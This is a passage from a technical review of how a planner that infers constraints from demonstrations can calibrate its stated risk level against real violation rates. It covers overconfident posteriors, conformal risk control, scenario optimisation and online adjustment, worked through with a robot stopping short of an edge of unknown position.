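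Sampling error has a similar effect. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) describes the "optimizer's curse", in which a planner that chooses the best option according to sampled estimates tends to choose one whose estimate is too favourable. Suppose a rule forbids a short cut with posterior probability 20%, and the planner checks it against 20 posterior samples at δ = 0.1. The planner accepts the short cut if at most two samples forbid it, which happens in about 21% of cases. With ten such short cuts and independent errors, it accepts at least one in about 90% of cases, and the risk is then twice the stated level.

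Experiments suggest that random errors in cost estimates matter less than systematic ones. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) studies how to choose treatment strategies when their costs are random and must be estimated. The planner was allowed to exceed its budget with a probability of at most 0.2. When the researchers added unbiased noise of up to 30% to the cost estimates, the chosen strategies had worse outcomes but never broke the constraint. When they made the estimates too low instead, the violation rate was zero up to a 10% underestimate, 0.7% at 30%, 9.2% at 40% and 33.1% at 50%. The margin in the chance constraint made up for moderate underestimates but not for larger ones. An inferred constraint that favours small forbidden regions is also biased towards underestimating risk, although the experiments didn't test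 one.

Errors can also make an agent too cautious. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that had to steer around a forbidden disk. When the constraint network was trained on only half of the workspace, or when the distance measurements were noisy, the planner stopped short of the goal because it detected unsafe regions that didn't exist. When the constraint was exact but the planner's model of movement had an 80% error in speed, it reached the goal but broke the constraint in three of five runs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, concludes more generally that satisfying a cost limit inside a model doesn't prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly.

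Breaking the constraint doesn't always earn more reward either. In another test by Chou and colleagues, a quadrotor had to cross a maze with uncertain obstacles using as little control effort as possible. A planner that required safety under every candidate constraint had a control effort of 6.29. An optimistic planner averaged 5.51 because it wasted effort exploring a passage that was probably a dead end. The planner that weighed effort against the probability of safety averaged 1.28. With a robot arm, the optimistic planner kept bumping into the shelf and replanning, so it moved the joints through 143 radians, compared with 8 for the planner that used its posterior. In both tasks, a violation blocks the way. When it doesn't, as on the robot's short cut, the permissive agent keeps its extra reward.

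### Variation between training runs

No experiment on inferred constraints appears to have measured how much results vary between random seeds at extreme risk levels. The Blocked Walker sweep stopped at 90% confidence. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* used 30 seeds per task, but it analyzed the remaining caution only at a 2% limit, so it can't show whether the variation grows as the limit tightens.

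The crowd simulations by Zhang and colleagues offer only indirect evidence, because they tested policies outside their training conditions and did not vary a risk level. Without the penalty for getting close to people, the standard deviation of the success rate across five seeds rose from 1.5 percentage points with 11 pedestrians to 6.7 with 21. With the scaled penalty, it was 2.2 and 2.5. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the 79.6% average success rate of the policy without the penalty in the densest crowd is clearly a poor guide to what a single training run would achieve.

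## Does a stated risk level predict the real violation rate?

The methods described so far don't guarantee that setting δ = 0.1 will lead to about one violation in ten trips. The 10% may refer to the learned constraint, the policy or the episodes, and the violation rates for these can differ even when the posterior is correct. When the posterior is too confident, the error grows as δ shrinks.

### Three probabilities behind one number

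Suppose a planner learns a constraint at 90% confidence and finds a policy that respects it. Three different probabilities then matter.

| Probability | What it describes | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the constraint | The learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one everywhere | The true constraint |
| Nominal risk | This particular policy breaks the true constraint | The true constraint |
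| Real violation rate | An episode contains a violation | Chance events within episodes |

A policy that respects the learned constraint can violate the true constraint only where the learned one is too lenient. Its nominal risk therefore can't exceed the probability that the learned constraint is too lenient somewhere, but it can be much lower. In the earlier example of ten routes, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrongly open, the chance that at least one is wrongly open is about 65%, but a policy that commits to one route in advance has a nominal risk of only 10%.

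As with the car on the wet road, the real violation rate depends on the true constraint. Without randomness, the robot that stops at 7.44 m for δ = 0.1 either always or never crosses the edge in a given building. Across many buildings, it would cross the edge in 10% of them, but only if the posterior is correct.

Randomness blurs this picture. Suppose wheel slip shifts the stopping point by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 m.

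| True position of the edge | Episodes in which the robot crosses it |
|---|---|
| 7 m | 81% |
| 8 m | 13% |
| 9 m | 0.1% |
| 10 m | Almost none |

Averaged over all buildings, the violation rate is about 11%. The rate in any one building is weak evidence about the risk level. An engineer who tested the robot only where the edge is at 8 m would measure 13% and might conclude that the 10% level was about right, but the close match would be a coincidence.

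### Fewer than 30% violations at 70% confidence

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues move from the first of these probabilities to the last when they treat violation rates below 30% as consistent with 70% confidence. They make the same claim for all four confidence levels they tested.

These results show that the violation rates stayed under a limit, but they don't show that the limit predicts the rates. An agent that never moved would also stay under 30%, and under 10% at 90% confidence. At 30% confidence the limit is 70%, which even a careless agent could meet. If the limits were calibrated, the measured rates would be close to 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% at the four confidence levels, but the paper's text doesn't give those rates.

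The fifty runs per task don't solve this problem. Each task has one true constraint, so the runs mostly show how much the result depends on the network's starting weights and on noise. To test the confidence level directly, researchers would have to check in many tasks whether the learned constraint was strict enough. Five tasks are too few, because if the constraint were strict enough in four of them, the true probability of this could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

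Exceeding the limit wouldn't prove the level wrong either, since noise alone may explain the violations in Biased Pendulum.

The level's literal meaning also fits these tasks poorly. It is the probability that the share of people who would call a trajectory safe is at least φ*. If the rule is that the robot must not go further back than x = −3, that share is 1 for every allowed trajectory and 0 for every forbidden one. Because φ* is always above zero, the share reaches φ* for every allowed trajectory and no forbidden one, whatever the confidence level.

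Tests of planned paths have a similar weakness. In their Gaussian process study, Chou and colleagues required a safety probability of 0.9 and showed five planned paths for a car and six for a quadrotor, all of which obeyed the true constraint. If each path independently had a 10% risk of violation, all eleven would be safe 31% of the time, and even with a 24% risk they would all be safe about 5% of the time. The paths aren't independent, because each group relies on a single inferred constraint, so they are weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

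### A calibration test for the feasibility network

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also tested calibration more directly. They simulated 500 trajectories, half of them feasible, and used the network's feasibility probability to label each one, with 0.5 as the cutoff. They then sorted the trajectories into five equally wide bins and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (|B| / 500) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|.

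The sum runs over the bins, and |B| is the number of trajectories in bin B. If a bin holds 100 trajectories with an average confidence of 0.9 and the network labels 80 of them correctly, the bin adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the error.

With 150 expert trajectories and 70% confidence, the method had a lower error in four of five environments than a variational baseline, which learns an approximate posterior over constraints. In the fifth, Biased Pendulum, the two had similar errors. According to the paper, the method did better because it compares directly with every expert trajectory.

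This test checks the network as a classifier and doesn't measure how often the policy breaks the rule. A score's accuracy depends on the mix of feasible and infeasible trajectories. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.9 to 180 of the 250 feasible trajectories and 20 of the 250 infeasible ones. The score is then exactly right, because 90% of the trajectories that receive it are feasible. A policy early in training might produce three infeasible trajectories for every feasible one. If the network makes errors at the same rates, only 75% of the policy's trajectories that score 0.9 would be feasible. For a policy that rarely breaks the rule, the same score would be too pessimistic.

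The measured error also depends on which probability the test used. If it used φ*, even a perfect posterior would show some error, because φ* at 70% confidence is deliberately lower than the best estimate. The test also covered only one confidence level, so it can't show whether changing the level has the right effect.

### An overconfident posterior

Even a planner that calculates its nominal risk exactly can be far off if its posterior is too narrow. Suppose the robot's posterior has a standard deviation of 2 m, but across buildings where the robot has seen similar demonstrations, the edge actually varies with a standard deviation of 3 m. The robot still stops at 10 + 2z(δ), so it crosses the edge with probability

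Φ(2z(δ) / 3).

The table compares this error with one where the spread is right but the edges are on average 1 m nearer than the robot believes.

| Nominal risk | Stopping point | Real rate if the spread is 3 m | Real rate if edges are 1 m nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.00 m | 50% | 69% |
| 10% | 7.44 m | 20% | 22% |
| 1% | 5.35 m | 6% | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 3.82 m | 2% | 0.5% |

With the overconfident posterior, the real violation rate is 2 times the nominal risk δ when δ is 10%, 6 times when it is 1% and 20 times when it is 0.1%. Each tenfold cut in δ lowers the real rate only about threefold. The robot gives up 1.5 m when δ goes from 1% to 0.1%, and the real violation rate is still 2%.

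The two kinds of error produce almost the same violation rate at a nominal risk of 10%, but at 0.1% one produces four times the rate of the other. An engineer who measures violations at a high risk level therefore can't predict the rate at a low one without knowing which kind of error the posterior has.

A posterior can also be too wide. If the edges really varied by only 1.5 m, the robot would cross them 4% of the time at a nominal risk level of 10% and 0.1% of the time at a nominal 1%. It would give up reward to avoid crossings that its risk level allows.

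### Experts who don't fit the model

The posterior depends on a model of how experts behave, including a parameter β that sets how strongly they favour high-reward trajectories. Suppose three drivers all take a 6-point detour instead of a 10-point short cut, and the prior probability of a rule against the short cut is 2%. If β = 0.5, a driver would take the detour 12% of the time without a rule, and the posterior probability of the rule rises to 92%. If β = 0.1, a driver would take it 40% of the time without a rule, and the posterior is 24%. A learner that assumes β = 0.1 when the drivers' true value is 0.5 will therefore greatly underestimate the risk that the short cut breaks a rule.

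In this example more trips would settle the question, since a single trip on the short cut would show that there is no rule. But more data doesn't always help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies uncertain rewards, proves that if the expert acts as if pursuing a reward other than the true one, the learner converges on the wrong reward, however many demonstrations it sees. If only β is wrong, the learned reward is the true one multiplied by a constant. The proof doesn't measure violations.

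Researchers can also misunderstand what the demonstrations reveal. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues, with theory and experiments, that constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable, not only the failures. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and braking at 8 m/s² needs 56 m to stop, so experts driving at that speed never get closer than 56 m. A truck that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 90 m. If it uses the car's learned constraint, it can satisfy the constraint at 60 m and still be unable to avoid a collision, however small δ is.

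Suboptimal demonstrators cause errors in both directions. If 1% of recordings contain a lapse, there is a 78% chance that at least one of 150 recordings does, and a true hard rule will then drop out of the posterior. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) avoids part of this problem by modelling experts who accept a limited probability of entering a forbidden state. An accidental slip then doesn't rule out the constraint, because the method evaluates the risk of the chosen action, not its outcome.

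Zhang and colleagues tested how accurately they could recover a constraint's limit from a single expert trajectory when they knew the constraint's form. The true limit was −3.0 in two simulated tasks. They recovered −2.98 for a running robot called HalfCheetah but −2.05 for BlockedAnt, which was too strict by almost a full unit. This error may come from imperfect demonstrations, as those for BlockedAnt fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well. An earlier method, ICSDICE, was too strict on HalfCheetah (−1.23) and too lenient on BlockedAnt (−3.99). Single estimates like these come with no measure of uncertainty, but engineers can check how well the demonstrations fit the optimality conditions without knowing the true limit.

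For uncertain rewards, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) derives two conditions under which a learner doesn't need a perfect expert. Either some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal, or the demonstrators vary enough that each seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one of them. The method also needs a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and that limit can be wrong.

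### Rules the learner can't represent

If the true rule is not among the candidates, the learner gives it zero probability from the start, and more demonstrations can make the learner more confident in a wrong rule. Chou and colleagues compared their Gaussian process method with one that builds every forbidden region from rectangular boxes. The box method made no errors when the true region consisted of two boxes and it was given this information. For a cup-shaped region, the box method with five boxes wrongly marked 22.6% of states as safe. For a tree made of three ellipsoids, it wrongly marked 14.9% as safe with six boxes. The Gaussian process method's best estimate wrongly marked 0.004% as safe for the cup and 0.6% for the tree.

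Rules about the order of events cause the same difficulty. A rule that a robot must visit a cleaning station before entering a laboratory doesn't forbid any single state. Some baselines in *ILCL* learn only rules about individual states and actions, so they can't express this one unless the state also records where the robot has been.

### Approximate posteriors

Even with the right model of experts and the right candidate rules, the calculation can produce the wrong posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this for uncertain rewards on 100 random gridworlds, each with five short demonstrations. It compared two faster approximations with 5,000 samples drawn from the true posterior for each gridworld. AVRIL, an earlier method, gave overconfident 90% credible intervals and averages biased towards the prior. The paper's own method gave intervals about as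 well calibrated as those from the samples.

AVRIL's result also depended heavily on a setting that controls how tightly its rewards and action values are linked. If the setting was too low, the posterior returned to the prior, and if it was too high, the posterior collapsed almost to a single point. When the posterior collapses, every risk level δ gives nearly the same plan.

*CP4SBI* (2025), which studies approximate posteriors in general, warns that a poor approximation can leave a credible set's actual coverage far from its stated coverage. Neither paper measures the effect on a constrained policy, but a planner that takes its risk limit from such a set will inherit the error.

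### Places without demonstrations

A policy can also go where the demonstrations give no information. McPherson and colleagues inferred forbidden states and actions from 100 simulated demonstrations in a gridworld, adding one constraint at a time. The fifth constraint they added was true, but the sixth was a false one at the boundary of the area the demonstrations covered. True constraints beyond that area were still undetected.

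A posterior that widens away from the data can prevent unsafe choices there, but it can also rule out many safe ones. In their car test, Chou and colleagues first marked a state as safe if the Gaussian process's average estimate was safe. This wrongly marked 1.7% of states as safe and 0.4% as unsafe. When they also required a margin of one standard deviation, only 0.3% were wrongly marked as safe, but 58.8% were wrongly marked as unsafe. Most of the additional states marked as unsafe were far from any demonstration.

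A new environment can send the policy to unfamiliar places even if the rule stays the same. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned reward penalties and cost functions from experts in four gridworlds. They then raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the probability of a random move from 5% to 10%. In the new gridworlds, policies that used the penalties broke the constraint, as the earlier comparison between penalties and rules would suggest, while policies that used the cost functions ended with no violations.

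The guarantee behind the second result covers only hard constraints, and only states and actions where breaking the rule would have been advantageous in both the old and the new environment. Where breaking the rule wouldn't have been advantageous in the old environment, the demonstrations provide no evidence of the rule. A confidence level established in one environment therefore doesn't automatically apply in another.

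Some violations are not caused by inference. Zhang and colleagues tested planners in four simulated mazes, and in three of them a planner that knew the true walls still broke the constraint because its controller cut corners. In the zigzag maze, the planner that knew the walls spent 6.0% of its time steps in violation, compared with 9.3% for the planner that used their learned constraint. Comparing the learned planner with a rate of zero would attribute all of its violations to inference, even though violations also occur without it.

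### Plotting nominal against real rates

Researchers in other fields test stated probabilities with a coverage plot, which compares the stated probability of each credible region with how often the region contains the truth. *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026) draws 4,096 pairs of true parameters and simulated data, computes a posterior from each data set, and counts how often the credible region contains the true parameters. With perfect calibration, the 90% region contains them 90% of the time, and the same holds at every other level, so all the points lie on the diagonal. *Simulation-based population inference of LISA's Galactic binaries* (2025), which concerns pairs of stars that a planned space observatory will detect, illustrates overconfidence with an 80% region that contains the truth only 60% of the time. Similarly, the central 80% interval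 of the robot with the overconfident posterior, from 7.44 m to 12.56 m, contains the edge in only 61% of buildings.

No study of inferred constraints appears to have published a plot like this for its policies. Making one would take these steps:

1. Draw a true constraint and generate demonstrations from experts who obey it.
2. Compute the posterior and plan at several risk levels.
3. Run each policy for many episodes under the true constraint and record the share with a violation.
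4. Repeat with new constraints, average the results, and plot them against the policies' nominal risk.

The number of constraints matters more than the number of episodes, because every episode under one constraint shares the same inference error. With 100 constraints and no other randomness, the standard error at a true rate of 10% is 3 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 10% from 20% but not from 13%. With 4,096 constraints, it drops to about half a point. Strict levels are still hard to check, because a nominal risk of 0.1% would produce only about four violations across 4,096 constraints, and a planner with twice that risk could easily produce a similar number.

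The plot must also show how often the policy violates the constraint, not just the coverage of credible intervals. Suppose the robot's posterior is centred on 10 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, but the edges really average 9 m with a standard deviation of 1.7 m. The 80% interval would still contain the edge in 80% of buildings, but the robot would cross the edge in 18% of them instead of 10%. Too many edges are nearer than the interval and too few are farther, so the two errors cancel out in the coverage, but only the near edges harm the robot.

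Researchers also need to report how they count violations. *ILCL* counts an episode as a violation if any time step breaks the rule, whereas Zhang and colleagues report the share of time steps in violation. A 4% rate by the second measure could mean that 4% of episodes break the rule throughout or that every episode breaks it briefly.

Even a perfect calibration plot proves little if the simulated experts come from the learner's own model. An exact posterior is then calibrated by construction, because the constraints come from its prior and the demonstrations follow its assumptions about experts. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) uses such simulations to find overconfident posterior approximations. They work well for that, but they can't reveal a wrong β, careless demonstrators or a missing feature. To find those errors, researchers would have to give human participants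 a rule, hide it from the learner, and repeat this with many rules.

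## How can the level be adjusted to match a target rate?

An engineer can choose a useful risk level without trusting the posterior. The robot with the overconfident posterior crossed the edge in 20% of buildings at δ = 0.1. To bring its real violation rate down to 10%, the engineer must set δ to about 0.027, which stops the robot at 6.16 m instead of 7.44 m. A real rate of 1% requires a δ of about 0.00024. The engineer can't get these values from the robot's own model, but can estimate them by counting real violations. Several methods use such counts to match a target rate, written α below, and each relies on an assumption that can fail.

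### Supervised trials

The most direct method is to plan a policy at some risk level, run it n times in a simulator or under supervision, and count the episodes that break the true constraint. The policy passes if an upper confidence bound on its violation rate is at most the target rate α. A policy whose true violation rate is exactly α would complete all n trials without a violation with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 1%, this probability falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 trials without a violation support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. This confidence describes the test, not the learned constraint. For α = 0.1%, the test requires 2,995 trials without a violation. A policy can still pass after a violation, but the 1% target then requires 473 trials in total, or 628 after two violations.

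A policy has to be much safer than the target to pass reliably. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% completes 299 trials without a violation only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time.

The trials must also be drawn independently from the conditions the agent will face in deployment. Repeated runs in one building all involve the same edge, so testing a claim about new buildings takes 299 different buildings, or a simulator with edges distributed as they are in real buildings.

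### Testing many levels at once

Engineers usually want to compare several risk levels, which weakens the test. Suppose 20 levels all have real violation rates just above 1%, and each gets its own 299 trials. Each has about a 5% chance of finishing with no violations, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An engineer who deployed a level that passed would be deploying an unsafe policy.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a problem of testing many hypotheses:

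1. List the candidate settings. For each one, the hypothesis to refute is that its real rate exceeds α.
2. Run the trials and compute a p-value for each setting, which is the probability of seeing so few violations if the rate were α. For violations that either happen or don't, this is a binomial probability. For graded losses, such as the size of an overshoot, the paper uses a more general inequality.
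3. Keep the settings that pass under a rule that limits the chance of even one false pass, for example to 5%.

The simplest such rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of levels. With 20 levels, each has to pass at 0.25%, so meeting the 1% target takes 597 clean trials per level instead of 299.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this extra work. The engineer decides the order in advance, starts with the level that seems safest, and moves to looser levels until one fails. Every level can use the full 5%, because a false pass can only occur if the first unsafe level in the sequence passes, and that happens at most 5% of the time. Any order gives a valid guarantee, but a poor one may end the search early. In the two-route example with the wrong posterior, it was the stricter level that broke the rule, so a search starting there would probably fail at once.

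The table shows this method applied to the robot with the overconfident posterior. The target is a real rate of 10%, and the robot tries each level in 200 buildings. A level passes if there are at most 12 crossings.

| Risk level δ | Real violation rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 56% |
| 2% | 8.5% | 12% |
| 5% | 13.6% | Under 0.1% |

The search will usually stop at 0.1% or 1%, although 2% also meets the target. With 2,000 buildings per level, the 2% setting would pass about 70% of the time, so running more trials increases the agent's reward as well as certainty.

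The guarantee covers every level that passes, so the engineer can pick the one with the highest estimated reward, even if the estimates come from the same trials. The guarantee requires independent trials from a fixed distribution.

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole policies. It predicts a policy's failure rate, then corrects the prediction using other policies whose failure rates were estimated from repeated runs. The correction limits how often the procedure approves an unsafe policy, but this limit is an average over policies, so it gives little assurance about any particular one.

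### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, need fewer labelled cases but give a weaker guarantee. The method starts from n calibration cases in which the engineer can work out the loss at every setting. It then chooses the loosest setting for which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ is the loss in case i and B is the largest possible loss. Adding B treats the next, unseen case as the worst possible one.

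Suppose an engineer measures the edge in 99 buildings and sets the loss to 1 if the robot would cross it and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, the condition is (crossings + 1) / 100 ≤ 0.1, so the robot may cross at most nine of the measured edges. It therefore drives as far as the tenth-nearest one. In a new building, the edge is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so the chance that it is nearer than the robot's stopping point is 10%. This holds for any continuous distribution of edges, and the engineer doesn't need to know that the posterior was too narrow. With the 3 m spread, the robot stops at about 6.1 m on average, slightly short of the ideal 6.16 m.

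A 1% target requires at least 99 cases and a 0.1% target at least 999, about a third as many as clean trials require. Fewer cases are enough because the guarantee limits the violation rate only on average over possible calibration sets. With a 10% target and 99 buildings, the robot's real rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets and exceeds 10% for nearly half of them. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed for a model to miss 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data with 1,000 calibration images each, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points.

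The method also requires that each loss never fall as the setting loosens. Otherwise, the real risk can be arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. One fix is to replace each loss with the worst loss at any equally or more cautious setting, which restores the guarantee but can be very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof needs only stability, meaning the chosen setting changes little when one case is removed from the data. Losses that never fall as the setting loosens are one way to get this stability.

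### When changing the level changes the data

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The robot example satisfies this because one measured edge determines the outcome for every stopping point. In most tasks, the engineer knows only what happened under the policy that ran. Changing δ sends the agent to other places, where the old data may be of little use. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this problem for controllers that improve over several episodes. A threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, so the method adds an offset that depends on how much the next policy differs. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) adjusts the threshold over several rounds, each time leaving a margin for the change that deploying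 the new threshold will cause.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead reweights the data. The method starts from a policy that already meets the target and a record of its violations. The engineer doesn't know how the world will respond to new behaviour, but does know how often each policy would choose each action. Suppose a cautious policy takes the short cut on 100 of 1,000 trips, each in a different building, and eight of those 100 trips break a rule. A bolder policy that takes the short cut on half its trips does so five times as often, so each violation counts five times and the estimated violation rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. With a 2% target, the robot may take the short cut on slightly less than a quarter of its trips, because the method also gives some weight to the next trip, which it counts as a violation.

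The method limits how much more often the new policy may choose any action than the safe policy does. It raises this limit step by step and stops just before the first value at which the corrected estimate exceeds the target rate, α. Picking the boldest policy that looks safe would run into the optimizer's curse. In a task that imitates protein design, over 80% of the sequences proposed by the unrestricted policy were infeasible. The method kept the infeasibility rate near its target, and moderate limits, with α above 0.6, slightly improved the best design because the policy wasted fewer attempts.

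This guarantee again holds only on average, and its exact form requires weights that take too much computation. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) approximate the weights more closely and add a margin that covers all the candidate policies at once, so that the chosen policy has only a small probability of exceeding the target. They prove this only in the limit of many rounds. In their tests on medical question answering, where the policy stayed fixed, their method and Learn then Test both stayed within their targets, but Learn then Test was much more conservative. They also show that Learn then Test may fail if the engineer reuses data from an earlier policy, because it does not correct for the shift. Fresh trials of each candidate avoid this problem.

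### Planning against sampled constraints

Scenario optimisation builds the safety margin into planning. The engineer draws N constraints at random and finds the best plan that satisfies all of them. *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (2020) gives the number that Calafiore and Campi (2006) proved sufficient. With probability at least 1 − β, the plan violates a newly drawn constraint with probability at most δ if

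N ≥ (2/δ) ln(1/β) + 2d + (2d/δ) ln(2/δ),

where d is the number of quantities the planner chooses. The robot chooses only a stopping point, so d = 1. For δ = 1% and β = 5%, the formula requires 1,661 edges. The robot would stop at the nearest one, and direct calculation shows that 299 are enough, for the same reason as with the clean trials. With ten quantities the formula requires 11,216, so it is of little use for a neural network policy with thousands of weights.

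The guarantee requires no assumption about the distribution of the constraints, but *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) lists other conditions, including that the constraints are convex and that every sampled problem has a solution. The second condition does not hold for tasks like flying the drone with the unknown payload.

Satisfying every sampled constraint lowers the reward, because one unusually strict constraint determines the plan. Campi and Garatti's sampling-and-discarding approach, also the subject of *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020), lets the planner drop some samples and accounts for this in the risk bound. For the robot, the calculation is the same as for trials with a few violations. The table uses the original posterior, with a 2 m spread, and a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

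| Sampled edges | Nearest edges discarded | Average stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 4.2 m |
| 473 | 1 | 4.6 m |
| 10,000 | 83 | 5.2 m |
| Exact posterior | – | 5.35 m |

According to *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (2017), choosing which samples to discard to increase reward gives less confidence than a randomised procedure does.

If the robot draws 10,000 edges from its own posterior, the bound limits only its nominal risk. To limit the real violation rate, an engineer can measure edges in real buildings instead. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) considers sampled constraints that are themselves unknown, and proves that replacing each one with a stricter version can't raise the plan's violation probability. An engineer could therefore collect demonstrations in many buildings and infer a cautious edge in each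 rather than measure it, as long as every inferred edge is at least as strict as the true one.

### Adjusting during deployment

An agent can also correct its own level as it works. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, update a setting x, where larger means bolder, after every outcome:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η (α − lossₜ).

Here η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5 m, the robot goes 5 cm further after each safe trip and stops 45 cm earlier after each crossing. Nine safe trips cancel one crossing, so if the stopping point stays within a fixed range, the long-run crossing rate converges to 10%.

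The proof needs no assumption about how buildings vary, and it holds even if an adversary chooses them. It does need a setting that is known to be safe, x_safe, such as not moving. If the setting takes K steps to become safe, the average loss after t trips is at most

α + ((x₁ − x_safe)/η + K) / t.

For a robot that starts at 7.44 m and is immediately safe when it stays at 0 m, the bound is 26% after 100 trips and 11.6% after 1,000. Raising η to 5 m lowers the bound after 100 trips to 12.5%, but the robot then stops 4.5 m earlier after each crossing and earns much less on the following trips.

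Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a recording of pedestrians. A simulated robot had to cross the scene while staying, on average, at least 2 m from the nearest person. A conservative planner never reached its goal, and an aggressive one reached it in 8.6 seconds but collided with someone. The adjusted planner took 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at the three larger step sizes. At the smallest step size it took 20 seconds and did collide, but it still met the target because its average distance was 3.3 m. A target for the average distance allows a few moments that are much too close. The test used one recording, with the same start and goal each time.

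Online adjustment relies on real violations, and it will cause them even where the agent could avoid them. Suppose the robot works in a single building whose edge is at 9 m and never moves. The robot creeps forward, crosses the edge, retreats and creeps forward again. One trip in ten ends in a crossing, although stopping at 8.9 m would always be safe. This method therefore suits random outcomes, or a fleet that meets many different constraints. When the uncertainty is about one fixed constraint, a crossing should change the posterior permanently instead of lowering the risk level for a few trips.

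### Who labels the violations

All of these methods require knowing whether the true constraint was broken. An agent that infers its constraint can't supply that information, because if it could recognise every violation, it wouldn't need to infer the constraint. Demonstrations from safe experts don't help much, because they contain no violations. A planner that used them as calibration cases would measure zero loss for the experts and learn nothing about a bolder policy. Reweighting them fails too, because they include no examples of what only the bolder policy would do. They can show how often the learned constraint wrongly forbids acceptable behaviour, so they can be used to calibrate over-caution but not the violation rate.

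No published study appears to have taken an agent that inferred its constraint from demonstrations and adjusted its risk level until the measured violation rate met a target. The closest work uses human judgement instead of demonstrations. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches many runs of a robot's policy and stops each run that becomes unsafe. The method records the state at which each unsafe run was stopped and measures its distance to the nearest other recorded state. It then marks as suspect every state within a threshold distance of a recorded one.

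With 25 unsafe runs and a target miss rate of 20%, the threshold is the 21st smallest of those distances, because 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, which rounds up to 21. On average over repeated data collection, the suspect region then contains at least 80% of the states at which the person would stop future runs. With N unsafe runs, the target miss rate can't go below 1/(N + 1), which is about 3.8% for 25 runs.

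In a simulated test, a quadcopter's policy crashed in 52% of its demonstrated runs because it didn't know where the obstacles were. If the warning system misses at most 20% of crashes, unannounced crashes are limited to 0.2 × 0.52, or about 10% of runs. With the warning system active, none of 50 test runs ended in a collision. An engineer who wanted unannounced crashes in at most 1% of runs would need a miss rate of 1.9%, which requires at least 51 unsafe runs. Because the method needs unsafe runs, it takes the fewest total runs when the policy fails often. If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs, collecting 25 failures takes about 25,000 runs.

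The guarantee covers the policy that the person watched. Feldman and colleagues also used the suspect region to change a controller's behaviour, which made it safer in 30 real flights. But a changed controller may fail in places where the old one never went, so someone would have to watch the new one too in order to calibrate it.

Simulators can produce labels without endangering anyone. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) trains a classifier on rendered images, half of which violate the constraint, calibrates it on the violating images, and passes the corrected constraint to a planner. This works because whoever sets up the simulation knows which images to count as violations. For the car, a simulator can label a collision, but it can't label a following distance as too short for a passenger unless someone has specified that distance.

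Another way to avoid labels is to measure errors against the learned model. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses a learned score to decide when a backup controller should take over from the task controller, and adjusts the switching threshold online so that the long-run average error rate is at most α. But the score only approximates true safety, and the method doesn't certify that the backup controller is safe. The real violation rate can therefore exceed α even when the measured error rate does not.

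People can also judge plans that the agent hasn't carried out. A reviewer could look at 299 proposed highway merges and mark those that come too close, so a bad plan wastes only the reviewer's time. This leaves out violations that happen when the car doesn't follow its plan exactly. The reviewer may also make mistakes. If the reviewer marks none of the 299 plans but overlooks one violation in five, the result supports a rate below 1.25% instead of 1%.

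## Can better knowledge of the constraint improve both sides of the trade-off?

Learning more about the constraint can shift the frontier, so that an agent gains reward without accepting more risk. Changing δ only moves the agent along the existing frontier. Suppose new demonstrations cut the standard deviation of the edge robot's posterior from 2 m to 1 m. At δ = 0.01, its stopping point moves from 5.35 m to 7.67 m, while its nominal risk stays at 1%. Under the old posterior, stopping at 7.67 m would have carried a 12% risk.

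| Risk level δ | Stop with a 2 m spread | Stop with a 1 m spread | Risk of the further stop under the old posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
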